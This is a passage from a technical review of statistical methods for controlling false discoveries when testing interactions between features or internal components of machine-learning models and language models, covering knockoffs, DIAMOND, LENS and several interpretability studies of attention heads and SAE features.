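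A feature that adds no information beyond the others is no more useful to the model than its copy, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. With 30 features at or above t and 2 at or below −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30 = 0.1. Candès and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the FDR at or below q for any number of features and any relation between features and outcome. Because of the added 1, a list at q = 0.1 must contain at least ten features, so the method is poorly suited to finding only two or three.

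### Knowing how the features are distributed

The proof assumes that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features. Classical regression instead specifies how the outcome depends on the features and assumes little about the features themselves. Candès and colleagues consider their assumption reasonable when the experimenter controls the features, as in gene knockout experiments or sensitivity analyses of climate models. It can also be reasonable when there is plenty of data without outcomes, or when researchers understand the features much better than the outcome. Candès and colleagues also give preliminary evidence that an estimated distribution can work.

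Random on/off patterns meet the assumption exactly, because the experimenter chooses the distribution. In the running example, each of the 16 SAE features is on with probability one half, so a new column of coin flips is a valid copy of a feature. Pair terms are harder to copy. With features coded as +1 and −1, the terms x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₁x₃ always multiply to +1, because each feature appears twice. If a researcher replaces only x₁x₂ with a product of new coin flips, the three terms multiply to −1 half the time. The swap changes the joint distribution, so the new term is not a valid copy.

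Natural activations are even harder to handle because they are sparse and correlated. This makes their joint distribution difficult to estimate, and the false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Knockoffs applied to SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to features from layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M. The study used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Of the sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and drew a copy of each from a normal distribution with the same estimated covariances. A logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero then predicted the labels from the 512 features and their 512 copies.

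At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 features (25%). Enkhbayar concludes that only about a quarter of highly active features carry information about the task.

The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weak. Controlling the FDR limits false selections, not missed features, so some of the 383 unselected features may carry information that the regression was too noisy to detect. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so two features that respond to the same words of praise could both go unselected because each adds little when the other is included.

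Enkhbayar presents the method as free of any normality assumption but uses normally distributed copies of the features. The feature with the third-highest statistic is active on only 5% of the sentences, while its copy is nonzero on nearly all of them. Swapping the two would visibly change the data, so the proof of FDR control doesn't apply, and Enkhbayar reports no simulation that would show the actual FDR. Even an FDR of 10% would be an average over repeated searches, so it would not support the paper's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of these 129 features are false.

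Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative statistics as misleading patterns. But the knockoff rule treats negative statistics as chance results and uses them to estimate how many positive ones are also due to chance.

The study provides little evidence about the network's computation because its outcome was the human label, not the network's output. A selected feature may track sentiment without the network ever using it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method shows association, not causation. The method also tests single features rather than pairs, of which the same 512 features form 130,816.

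### Extending knockoffs to pairs

With p features and one copy of each, there are 2p(p − 1) pairs, not counting pairs of a feature with its own copy. A quarter of these contain two originals, half contain an original and a copy, and a quarter contain two copies. Pairs that contain a copy can serve as controls for the original pairs only if their scores are comparable.

Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, found that ordinary interaction scores are not comparable between original features and their knockoffs, the synthetic copies used to estimate how many selected pairs are false. They trained a small neural network whose first layer has one unit for each feature. That unit receives both the original and its copy, with equal starting weights, so the two compete during training. They then scored every pair from the network's weights or second derivatives. Two features that matter separately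 tended to get a high score even when they did not interact. Copies have no real effects of their own, so pairs of copies did not have this advantage, and the search underestimated the number of false pairs.

DeepROCK corrects for this by dividing each pair score by the square root of the product of the two features' separate importance scores. Suppose two important features each score 4 separately and 2 as a pair, while two copies each score 1 separately and 0.5 as a pair. Both pairs then have a calibrated score of 0.5.

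*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, a method for a wider range of models that estimates the correction from the data. It fits a regression that predicts each pair's raw score from its two features' individual scores and a fixed bias for each feature. The residual is the pair's interaction score. This works only if most pairs don't interact, because otherwise the regression would also remove real interactions from the scores.

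Pairs also need a different threshold rule. Suppose that c pairs of copies and m mixed pairs score above the threshold. Pairs with two useless members should be spread evenly over the four combinations of original and copy, so they account for c original pairs and 2c mixed pairs. The remaining m − 2c mixed pairs join a relevant original to a copy. There should be equally many original pairs that join a relevant feature to a useless one. The estimated number of false original pairs is

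c + (m − 2c) = m − c

DIAMOND estimates the number of false pairs above the threshold by subtracting the number of pairs of copies from the number of mixed pairs, which contain one original feature and one copy. It then divides this estimate by the number of original pairs above the threshold. With 20 original pairs, 6 mixed pairs and 2 pairs of copies, the estimate is 4 false pairs, or 20% of the 20 original pairs.

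The count leaves out pairs of relevant features that do not interact. The calibration therefore has to remove all of these pairs' advantage, or they will enter the list without raising the estimated FDR.

The rule also lacks the added 1 of the single-feature version. If the highest-scoring pair consists of two original features, the estimated number of false pairs is zero, and DIAMOND reports at least that pair at any q. When no features interact and all scores are comparable, this happens a quarter of the time. The rule can also be met further down the ranking, and in a large pool of randomly ranked pairs, about two thirds of searches would report something false. Adding the 1 back would have a drawback too, since any list reported at q = 0.2 would then need at least five pairs.

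DeepROCK and DIAMOND both kept the FDR below the target of 0.2 in their developers' own tests, which used ten simulated functions with 30 features, of which ten mattered. Neither method did so without its calibration. Permutation p-values combined with the Benjamini-Hochberg or Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure also failed to control the FDR.

Chen and colleagues also tested DIAMOND with copies made by shuffling each column. The FDR stayed controlled, and they took this as evidence that the method tolerates invalid copies. But they had drawn the features independently, which makes a shuffled column practically a valid copy, so the test provides little evidence about correlated features.

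The researchers applied DeepROCK to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit flies with a target false discovery rate of 0.1. One type of score gave 17 pairs of proteins and the other gave 14. Established interactions or database entries supported 12 of the 17 and 11 of the 14. The researchers attribute the rest to chains, in which A interacts with B and B with C, so that A and C also get a high score. If the lists are meant to contain only direct interactions, up to 29% of the first and 21% of the second could be false, although the records of known interactions are incomplete.

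### Replication in a second model

LENS, the method from *Beyond Interaction Scores*, needs no copies and no model of how the features are distributed. It counts an interaction as real if the same learning algorithm finds it again in independent data, at a strength that matters. This combines the retraining null with a minimum-effect null. The procedure is:

1. Divide the data into three parts, and train a discovery model on the first.
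2. For each pair of features, set the two features to every combination of 12 values each, take the other features from real rows, and tabulate the average predictions.
3. From each cell, subtract its row mean and column mean, and add back the overall mean. The result is a residual table, which is zero everywhere if the two effects add. The pair's strength is the root-mean-square of its cells.
4. Fix the strength that each pair must reach, then train a confirmation model on the second part of the data. Build its residual tables with rows from the third part.
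5. Multiply the two models' residual tables cell by cell, average the products and divide by the mean square of the discovery table. This is the replication ratio.
6. Multiply the ratio by the discovery strength to get the reproduced strength. Test whether it exceeds the required strength, with one BY correction over all pairs.

The example below shows why the ratio compares whole tables. Its first feature has three values and its second has two. The cells shown are for the second feature's first value, and the cells for its other value have the opposite sign.

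| First feature | Discovery model | Confirmation model A | Confirmation model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Medium | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| High | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Replication ratio | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Model A has half of the discovery pattern. Model B's interaction is as strong as the original but has a different pattern, so it counts as a failure to replicate.

The reproduced strength must exceed all three of these limits:

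- a quarter of the pair's own discovery strength
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions

The 2% limit, called the scale floor, is necessary because two fits can make the same mistake. For example, an outcome might be the sum of two features' effects, with no interaction, and be fitted by a decision tree with three leaves. The tree splits the data on the first feature, then splits only one of the two branches on the second. The second feature therefore has an effect in one branch and none in the other, which is a false interaction. A second tree trained on new data would do the same, and the replication ratio would be close to 1. Comparing independent fits cancels their random errors on average, but not the errors that the learning algorithm makes every time.

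In an example from French motor insurance, the strongest interaction in one discovery model was between vehicle age and brand, with a strength of 0.151 on the log scale of claim rates. The confirmation model reproduced 0.118 of it, well above the test's limit of 0.038. The fifth-strongest interaction, between vehicle age and region, had a strength of 0.060, but the confirmation model reproduced only 0.0019. Both models had learned regional corrections for new cars, but the corrections did not match.

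### Results with up to 1,225 pairs

The simulations in *Beyond Interaction Scores* used 20,000 rows and 10, 30 or 50 features, which form 45, 435 or 1,225 pairs. They tested DIAMOND and three other kinds of method. The first tests Friedman's H², a score that divides a pair's interaction by the total variation in the pair's joint effect. This test compares each score with scores from 100 models refitted to data simulated without interactions. The second, iLOCO-Split, refits the model without one feature of a pair, without the other and without both, then compares the losses. In the third, FAST ranks the pairs, and the loss on validation data determines how many to keep, up to 20.

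The table gives averages over 20 runs. The first four columns of numbers come from data in which three pairs of features interact, and the last column comes from data with no interactions. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of listed interactions that are false, and power is the share of real interactions found.

| Method | List size, 45 pairs | List size, 1,225 pairs | FDP, 1,225 pairs | Power, 1,225 pairs | Runs with a false pair when none interact, 1,225 pairs |
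|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 10% |
| LENS, neural network | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 90% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 65% |
| H² with refits | 3.5 | 73.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% |
| iLOCO-Split | 15.2 | 399.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 45% |
| FAST | 16.1 | 20.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 30% |

The refit tests found all three interactions but also many false ones. Most of the false pairs from H² consisted of two irrelevant features, because H² can be high even when an interaction is tiny. For example, if a model predicts 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + 0.001x₃x₄, with every feature equal to +1 or −1, the real interaction between x₁ and x₂ gets an H² of 1/101. The negligible one between x₃ and x₄ gets the maximum of 1, because neither feature has a main effect.

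The H² test also had to use a normal approximation to get its p-values. When p-values were instead based on ranks among the 100 refits, the test reported no interactions in any of 440 runs, as expected, because 100 refits can't produce small enough p-values. Keeping three of the 1,225 pairs with rank-based p-values would take about 63,000 refits and five days on one graphics card, whereas LENS trained two models and took about four minutes.

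FAST chose its maximum of 20 pairs in every run where three of the 1,225 pairs were real interactions. In 83% of its false pairs, one feature had a main effect, and the pair term helped to fit the curvature of that effect.

DIAMOND met its target FDR of 0.2 when three pairs of features interacted, but not when none did. When none interact, every reported pair is false, so the FDR is the share of runs that report any pair. With XGBoost, 96% of DIAMOND's false pairs consisted of two features with main effects, a kind of pair that its FDR estimate leaves out. Lowering the target to 0.05 barely changed its lists, as one would expect if many short lists have an estimated FDR of exactly zero.

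On the ten functions that DIAMOND's developers used, DIAMOND kept its FDP within the target, at 0.07 with XGBoost and 0.10 with a neural network. LENS reported no false pairs. It found 62% of the real interactions with XGBoost and 66% with the network, while DIAMOND found 31% and 29%. Many of the missed interactions were smaller than 2% of the function's standard deviation. Above that level, LENS found 91% with XGBoost and all of them with the network, while DIAMOND found 45–47%. The 2% cutoff favours LENS because it equals the scale floor. With a 1% cutoff, LENS found 76–81% and DIAMOND found 38%.

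LENS's developers made these comparisons themselves. They excluded from the results the three pilot runs they used to choose the scale floor, but they designed several of the simulations, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### What the floor and the second model contribute

Removing parts of LENS one at a time shows which ones keep out false pairs. The results below are for XGBoost with 1,225 pairs.

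| Rule | List size when three pairs interact | FDP | Runs with a false pair when none interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LENS | 3.0 | 0.01 | 10% |
| No scale floor | 7.2 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Discovery model only | 6.1 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Both models above the floor, patterns not compared | 5.9 | 0.49 | 100% |

The floor mattered even more for the neural network. Without it, LENS selected an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs as interactions when there were none, because the two networks shared many weak patterns.

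The benefit of a second model came from comparing its interaction patterns with those of the first. Using it only to confirm that an interaction was strong hardly helped, because both models tend to show some interaction in the same feature pairs.

The significance test made almost no difference with this much data. Changing its level from 0.01 to 0.2 left every list from the simulations unchanged, because most pairs were many standard errors from the limit. The length of the list therefore depends mainly on the scale floor. With a floor of 1%, LENS with XGBoost reported a pair in a third of the runs without interactions. With a floor of 5%, its power for interactions above 2% fell from 91% to 64%.

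The formal guarantee is also narrower than the simulation results might suggest. With enough evaluation rows, LENS controls the FDR for the claim that the confirmation model reproduces the discovery model's pattern. The guarantee holds for these two models, treated as fixed. It does not extend to a third model or establish that the process that generated the data contains the interaction.

### Correlated features

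That last limitation caused LENS's clearest failure. In one simulation only x₀ and x₁ interacted, but x₂ and x₃ were noisy copies of them, each with a correlation of 0.9. Both XGBoost models learned the weaker proxy interactions described earlier. In 19 of 20 runs with 1,225 pairs, LENS reported the real pair and two proxy pairs, and the average FDP was 0.67. With a neural network the FDP was 0.03, because the network hardly used the proxies.

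A higher scale floor could remove the proxies. Raising it to 10% lowered the FDP with XGBoost to 0.03, but LENS then missed 84% of the interactions above 2% on the ten benchmark functions. DIAMOND did not solve the problem either. With 1,225 pairs, its FDP was 0.35 using XGBoost, where it missed the real pair in 45% of runs, and 0.12 using a neural network, where it missed the real pair in 80%.

The proxy pairs are false only as claims about the process behind the data, so a researcher explaining the fitted models should still report them. *Beyond Interaction Scores* suggests that a confirmation model of a different type would probably drop the proxies, along with any true interaction that only one type of model can represent. The paper does not test this.

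Replication also gives unstable lists when all the interactions are weak. On two credit datasets with 253 candidate pairs each, LENS kept an average of 2.0 pairs on the first and 5.2 on the second. Across five ways of splitting the data, two lists shared on average only 5% of the pairs that appeared in either list on the first dataset, and 21% on the second. On the insurance data, where interactions were stronger, 11 of the 36 pairs appeared in at least four of the five lists.

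### A second fit for internal components

LENS, DIAMOND and DeepROCK test the input features of predictive models, such as a driver's age or a patient's blood pressure, so their results do not show how well similar methods would work for attention heads or SAE features. Researchers could still apply replication to internal components, but they would have to decide what to compare and what counts as a second fit.

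An on/off experiment gives a residual table with four cells. Each cell equals the four-run contrast divided by 4, with a plus or minus sign, so the table contains one independent number. The replication ratio is then the second contrast divided by the first, and there is no pattern across cells to compare.

This makes the test much weaker. Suppose an interaction varies randomly between trained networks, with an average of zero and a typical size far above the floor. The second contrast would still exceed a quarter of the first, with the same sign, 42% of the time. With 100 independent contrasts, for instance from 100 types of prompt, the chance of a ratio above a quarter falls below 1%. Setting each component to 12 levels of activity, instead of switching it on and off, would give a table with 121 independent numbers.

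The choice of second fit determines which claim a successful replication supports:

| Second fit | What both fits share | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| New on/off patterns | prompts, SAE and network | The pair interacts on these prompts |
| New prompts | SAE and network | This network has the interaction on prompts of this kind |
| New SAE seed | network | The interaction does not depend on one particular SAE |
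| Network retrained with a new seed | training data and method | Training on this dataset tends to produce the interaction |
| Network retrained on separate data | training method | Training on data of this kind tends to produce the interaction |

Using new prompts is easiest, because the components stay the same and nothing needs retraining. The procedure is close to testing a short list on a fresh sample, with an added strength requirement. This is enough if the goal is to predict what ablating two heads will do to a particular network.

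A researcher who uses a new SAE must first match its features to those of the original. If an original feature has split into two, a fair test removes both together. If a feature has no clear counterpart, the researcher should report its pairs as untested, not as false.

A retrained network comes closest to LENS's definition of a real interaction. Heads have to be matched between the two networks by what they do, since the head in the same position may have a different role. Training the second network on separate data guards against accidental patterns in a shared dataset.

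A single retrained network is also weak evidence, whether or not it reproduces the interaction. If contrasts are normally distributed across networks with a mean of 0.05 logits and the earlier example's standard deviation of 0.2, a new network would have a positive contrast only about 60% of the time.

These second fits don't remove errors that come from the measurement itself, such as the apparent redundancy that a probability scale can create. Repeating the measurement on a different output scale, or with a different replacement activity, would test for such errors.

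## How many interactions hold up inside trained networks

Five studies from 2026 measured joint effects between internal components, but none tested every pair in a large pool and corrected for the number of pairs. Some of their evidence concerns many pair terms taken together. Most of the rest concerns a few pairs or groups that researchers picked because earlier work suggested they would interact. Neither kind of evidence shows what share of all pairs in a network interact.

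### Pair terms that help as a group

The running example covers three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six tasks, for 18 settings in total. Ma and colleagues scored each surrogate fit by its rank fidelity, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the test patterns (1 is a perfect ordering). Fits with only main effects averaged 0.978. Adding the 120 pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the score in every setting.

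That gain closes about four fifths of what was already a small gap to a perfect ordering. Pair terms also help a researcher pick the test pattern with the highest output. A choice based on the main effects falls short of the best pattern by 2.7% of the range of outputs on average, compared with 0.5% when pair terms are included.

Extra coefficients alone do not explain the improvement. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen products of three features. In all 18 settings, these fits ranked the test patterns less accurately than fits with main effects alone, while fits with the pair terms ranked them more accurately.

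The starting score is high partly because the features in the 18 settings come from fairly late layers, after which the network has little computation left in which they could interact. On a name-copying task in GPT-2 small, main effects left about 30% of the variation unexplained at layer 4 but only 1% at layer 10. The score also depends on the choice of components. When the researchers replaced the SAE features with random rotations of the same 16 directions, main effects left more of the variation unexplained in every setting. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%.

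Pair terms helped less reliably in a second experiment, which added 16 fixed feature directions to Llama-3.1 8B while it answered exam questions. Over all 1,400 questions, pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779. Within individual subjects of 100 questions each, however, they increased prediction error in five of the 14 subjects, including law and physics. Some subjects probably had too little signal to estimate the 120 extra coefficients.

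### Which of the 120 pairs are real

Ma and colleagues report no test of any single pair, and a hypothetical example shows why the group result can't replace one. Suppose that main effects leave 4% of the variation in output unexplained, that pairs account for 3 of those 4 percentage points, and that larger combinations account for the last one. The researcher fits all 137 coefficients to 256 patterns and treats the larger combinations as noise. The table compares two ways the pair effects could be distributed:

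| Pair effects | Unexplained on new patterns, main effects only | Unexplained on new patterns, with pair terms | Typical t-statistic of a real pair | Pairs expected to pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal across all 120 pairs | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.7 | about 4 |
| Equal across 10 pairs, zero for the rest | 4.3% | 2.2% | 6.0 | about 10 |

Predictions improve by the same amount in both cases, and an F-test of all 120 terms together would give about 7 in either case, far above the 5% threshold of 1.35. But all 120 interactions are real in the first case, though the researcher can confirm only about four of them, and 110 of the 120 are false in the second.

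More patterns would separate the two cases. With about 900 patterns instead of 256, each pair in the first case would have an 80% chance of passing. To check that their group results were stable, Ma and colleagues already recorded 1,920 patterns per prompt, in five independent sets of 384, for 50 prompts in each of nine settings. The pair coefficients could be tested on those recordings without running the network again.

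### Forty-four pairs of attention heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested individual pairs of heads in the indirect object identification circuit of GPT-2 small. They ablated heads by replacing their activity with activity from a prompt that used different names and repeated none of them.

Their theorem splits the effect of ablating any set of components into the effect of each component alone plus one interaction for every subset of two or more. For example, three components have three pair interactions and one three-way interaction. The circuit's 26 heads have 325 pair interactions and about 67 million interactions in all. Four-run contrasts therefore cover only a small part of the possible effects of removing many heads at once.

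Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested four S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. They paired each one with nine earlier heads that detect the repetition and pass on its position, and with the two negative name movers, for a total of 44 pairs. Over 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval excluded zero for every pair.

With the sign convention used here, the 36 contrasts with earlier heads run from +0.004 to +0.503 logits. The heads work in series, so removing one does less damage when the other is already gone. The eight contrasts with negative name movers run from −0.112 to −0.630. Removing one of the S-inhibition heads, for example, halves the harm done by the stronger negative name mover, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits.

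The study states no correction for multiple tests, but its published figures allow a conservative check. The widest of the 44 intervals extends 0.032 logits on either side of the estimate. If all 44 were that wide, these numbers would still pass:

| Requirement | Pairs that pass, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| 95% interval excludes zero | 44 |
| Bonferroni over the 44 pairs | at least 28 |
| Bonferroni over all 10,296 pairs of heads | at least 23 |
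| Bonferroni over all 10,296 pairs, against a margin of 0.05 logits | at least 16 |

At least half of the pairs would therefore remain significant after a correction for testing every pair of heads in the network. Several of the other interactions are tiny, if they are real at all. The smallest contrast, 0.004 logits, changes the odds between two names by 0.4%.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested all six pairs among the first four MLPs on the task of completing a year. Every interval excluded zero, and each contrast kept its sign when the researchers changed the ablation method. All six would remain significant after correcting for the 66 pairs among the network's 12 MLPs.

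### One component against many

Testing each head against the rest of the network takes 144 tests for GPT-2 small, instead of the 10,296 needed to test every pair of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure this interaction as the difference between two patching effects. For the strongest name mover, copying its clean activity into a corrupted run raised the correct name's lead by 2.575 logits, while replacing its activity in the clean run lowered the lead by only 0.294. The interaction between this head and everything that bypasses it is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281 logits.

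Of the 26 heads in the circuit, 25 have an interval that excludes zero, and all 25 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 144 tests. But these results don't show which partners a head interacts with, and a head with one redundant partner and one synergistic partner could show no interaction overall.

Contrasts between large groups have the same limitation. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit therefore raise the lead while the circuit is intact and reduce it once the circuit is ablated, a contrast of about +2.5 logits. This interaction is well established, but it sums over 3,068 pairs and all the larger combinations that span the two groups.

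### Backup heads

The eight backup heads in this circuit are the best-known redundancy in a language model, but the evidence varies from head to head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each one's interaction with the three name movers as a group. Seven of the eight intervals exclude zero, but only four of the interactions are larger than 0.05 logits. Those four are 0.07, 0.10, 0.26 and 0.60, all with the sign expected from redundancy. Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers have interactions of 0.02 or less.

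Gong and colleagues searched for backups among all 141 remaining heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has three steps:

1. Remove each candidate head from the intact network and measure how much the output probabilities change.
2. Remove the three name movers, then remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

The growth in a head's effect combines the pairwise interactions between that head and each of the three name movers with all larger interactions that include the head and at least one name mover. The search needs 284 evaluations of the prompt set. Gong and colleagues also report that removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

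In the resulting ranking, a randomly chosen documented backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network reached 67%. To check that the result depended on the name movers in particular, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effects of removal. Rankings based on those sets placed a documented backup above another head 40% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

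A ranking can be good even when the interactions are small, because a head with a small effect still ranks high if most others have none. This result is therefore compatible with the near-zero contrasts for some backup heads. The ranking also doesn't give an error rate for a short list. Its average precision is 56%, which is the share of documented backups among the heads listed so far, measured at each documented backup and then averaged.

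Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups. The original researchers said they "arbitrarily" chose the eight documented heads, which belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues held the top eight heads in their own ranking at their normal outputs so that these heads could not compensate for the missing name movers. This lowered the right name's lead by 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented eight.

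The method's ranking was much less informative beyond these backups. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests, covering four kinds of head, to compare the growth score with a direct measure of how much each head compensated. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.20. This is evidence of a general tendency, but the score is little help in picking particular heads.

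### Redundancy in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, claims that synergy is absent in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. In a companion study, Kendiukhov had removed 20 pairs of SAE features that belonged to the same biological pathway and found no synergy. The new experiment removed eight triplets of features, seven from a single pathway and one spanning two, and recorded how features in a later layer responded.

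For each responding feature, Kendiukhov calculated

ratio = |d(all three removed)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is Cohen's d, the mean change divided by a standard deviation. A ratio below 1 counts as redundancy and a ratio above 1 as synergy. The median for pairs was 0.74, and the average for same-pathway triplets was 0.59. Of 5,000 responses to the triplets, 94.1% counted as redundant, 5.8% as additive and seven (0.14%) as synergistic. Kendiukhov concludes that the model's circuits are fundamentally redundant and have no synergy.

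The ratio alone cannot support that conclusion, because additive effects can also push it below 1. For example, removing A might raise a later feature's activity by one unit, and removing B might lower it by one. If these effects add, removing both leaves the activity unchanged and the ratio is 0.

The standard deviation can cause a similar problem. Kendiukhov does not say whether it is the standard deviation of the activations or of each cell's change in activation. Suppose it is the latter, and two features have additive effects of equal size that vary independently between cells. Removing both doubles the mean change but multiplies the standard deviation by √2, so d rises by a factor of only √2 and the ratio is 1/√2 = 0.71. For three features it is 1/√3 = 0.58. These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, so the apparent increase in redundancy from pairs to triplets could be an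 artefact of the measure. Under the same assumptions, a triplet would count as synergistic only if its joint effect were more than 1.7 times the additive prediction. The four-run contrast on raw activations would avoid both problems.

Kendiukhov also removed each of 4,065 features separately and counted 1,393,850 "significant" links to features in three later layers, though these are effects of single features, not interactions. A link counted if its effect size |d| was above 0.5 and the effect was consistent across cells, with no correction for testing up to 56 million candidate links. With 20 cells, a d of 0.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, if d is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 10⁻⁹.

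### What a correction removes

Of the five studies, only Bleher's states a correction for multiple tests. The method tests every ordered pair of the seven or eight hidden neurons (42 or 56 possible links), then larger groups, with a separate Bonferroni correction at each group size. In the hand-written network with eight hidden neurons, 10 of the 56 links passed for each quadrant.

Bleher varied the correction and found that it occasionally removed links, which considerably changed the number of larger groups. A group can enter the complex only if all its smaller ordered parts are in it. With eight neurons, one link can belong to up to 18 ordered groups of three and 180 ordered groups of four, and losing the link removes them all. The total number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a correction removes.

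The same rule can hide redundancy, as screening on main effects does. If either of two neurons is enough to drive a third, the complex may leave out both links, and the method then never tests the two neurons together.

### What chosen pairs cannot show

With 44 pairs named in advance, each estimate has to be at least 3.3 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.6 when testing all 10,296 pairs. Picking pairs by hand is therefore the right approach for checking a particular claim, such as whether two heads work in series.

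But we can infer almost nothing about the other pairs from the success rate among chosen ones. Suppose that 300 of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads interact, or about 3%. A researcher who knows the circuit could choose 44 of those 300 and find that all 44 interact. The 44 pairs above came from a circuit that earlier researchers assembled by finding heads that influence each other, so a high success rate was already likely.

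Selection can also miss important components. In the companion study, Kendiukhov traced links only from features with a known biological meaning. In the exhaustive search, which covered every active feature, eight of the 20 features with the most links had no known biological meaning.

A random sample of pairs would let us estimate how common interactions are. If 3 of 100 randomly chosen pairs interacted, the 95% interval would be 0.6% to 8.5%, or roughly 60 to 880 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Twenty pairs would be too few even if they were chosen at random, because finding no synergy among them would be compatible with synergy in up to 14% of all pairs.

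Vaidvanathan and colleagues exhaustively checked 129 transformers compiled from programs with Tracr and found that in 99 of them no component interacted with the rest of the network. They attribute this to the compiler, which stores each variable in its own directions, and warn that trained networks probably differ in this respect.

Testing every pair of heads in a small trained model is feasible. Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds on one graphics card, or about 2,400 runs per second. At that speed, measuring all 10,296 pairs on 1,000 prompts would take about an hour and a quarter. If the standard errors were no larger than those for the 44 chosen pairs, an interaction of 0.09 logits would pass the Bonferroni threshold at least 80% of the time. The same experiment on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B would take about 22 days on one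 card.

The table sets out what each study tested and what it left unreported:

| Study | Tested | How chosen | Null hypothesis | Correction | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 120 pairs of SAE features per prompt | the 16 most active features | not reported for single pairs | not reported | single pairs not reported; the group helped in 18 of 18 settings |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues, heads | 44 of 10,296 pairs | known roles in a circuit | exact zero | not reported | 44 uncorrected; at least 23 if corrected for all pairs |
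| Vaidvanathan and colleagues, backup heads | 8 heads, each against the name movers | known roles in a circuit | exact zero | not reported | 7 uncorrected |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues, MLPs | 6 of 66 pairs | the first four MLPs | exact zero | not reported | 6 |
| Gong and colleagues | 141 heads, each against the name movers | all remaining heads | none, since the method ranks heads | none | no cutoff; backups ranked above other heads 94% of the time |
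| Kendiukhov, pairs | 20 pairs of SAE features | same biological pathway | not reported | not reported | no synergy |
| Kendiukhov, triplets | 8 triplets, 5,000 responses | related pathways | none, since a ratio decides | not reported | 7 responses counted as synergy |
| Bleher | 56 links, then larger groups | all hidden neurons | minimum effect | Bonferroni within each group size | 16 to 212 links and groups per quadrant in one trained network; interactions not tested |

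## Why several different explanations fit almost equally well

A significance test applies to a pair of features within one particular fit. It doesn't show whether another fit with a different list of interactions would predict almost as well. Some researchers therefore study all the fits that predict nearly as well as the best one.

### The Rashomon set

Let F be the class of fits that a researcher is willing to consider, L(f) the loss of a fit (its average prediction error) and f* the fit with the lowest loss. The near-equivalent fits are

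R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best model's loss, where ε is the extra loss that the researcher regards as unimportant. The name comes from a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

*Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) also gives a relative version, L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L(f*), which is of little use when the best loss is zero. Nobody knows f* for a neural network, so researchers use a trained reference model instead. Its loss is at least as high as that of f*, so the set around it contains every model in the set around f* and possibly some that fit worse.

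The Rashomon set can grow very quickly as the tolerance ε increases. If a surrogate fit has uncorrelated terms coded as +1 and −1, and the output is scaled to have variance 1, changing one coefficient by d from its best value raises the mean squared error by d². The near-equivalent fits therefore fill a ball of radius √ε around the best coefficients. With the 137 coefficients of the running example, doubling ε multiplies the volume of this ball by about 4 × 10²⁰. But it lets any single coefficient move only 41% further from its best value, so the coefficient of a particular interaction may be almost fixed even when the Rashomon set is huge.

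For interactions, it is more useful to count the different lists of terms. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes this measure for additive models, and *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* approximates the allowed coefficients for each list with an ellipsoid. In the earlier hypothetical example, pairs explained 3% of the variation in output, divided equally among either 10 or all 120 pairs. Leaving out a pair costs exactly what it explains, so the number of lists within the tolerance is:

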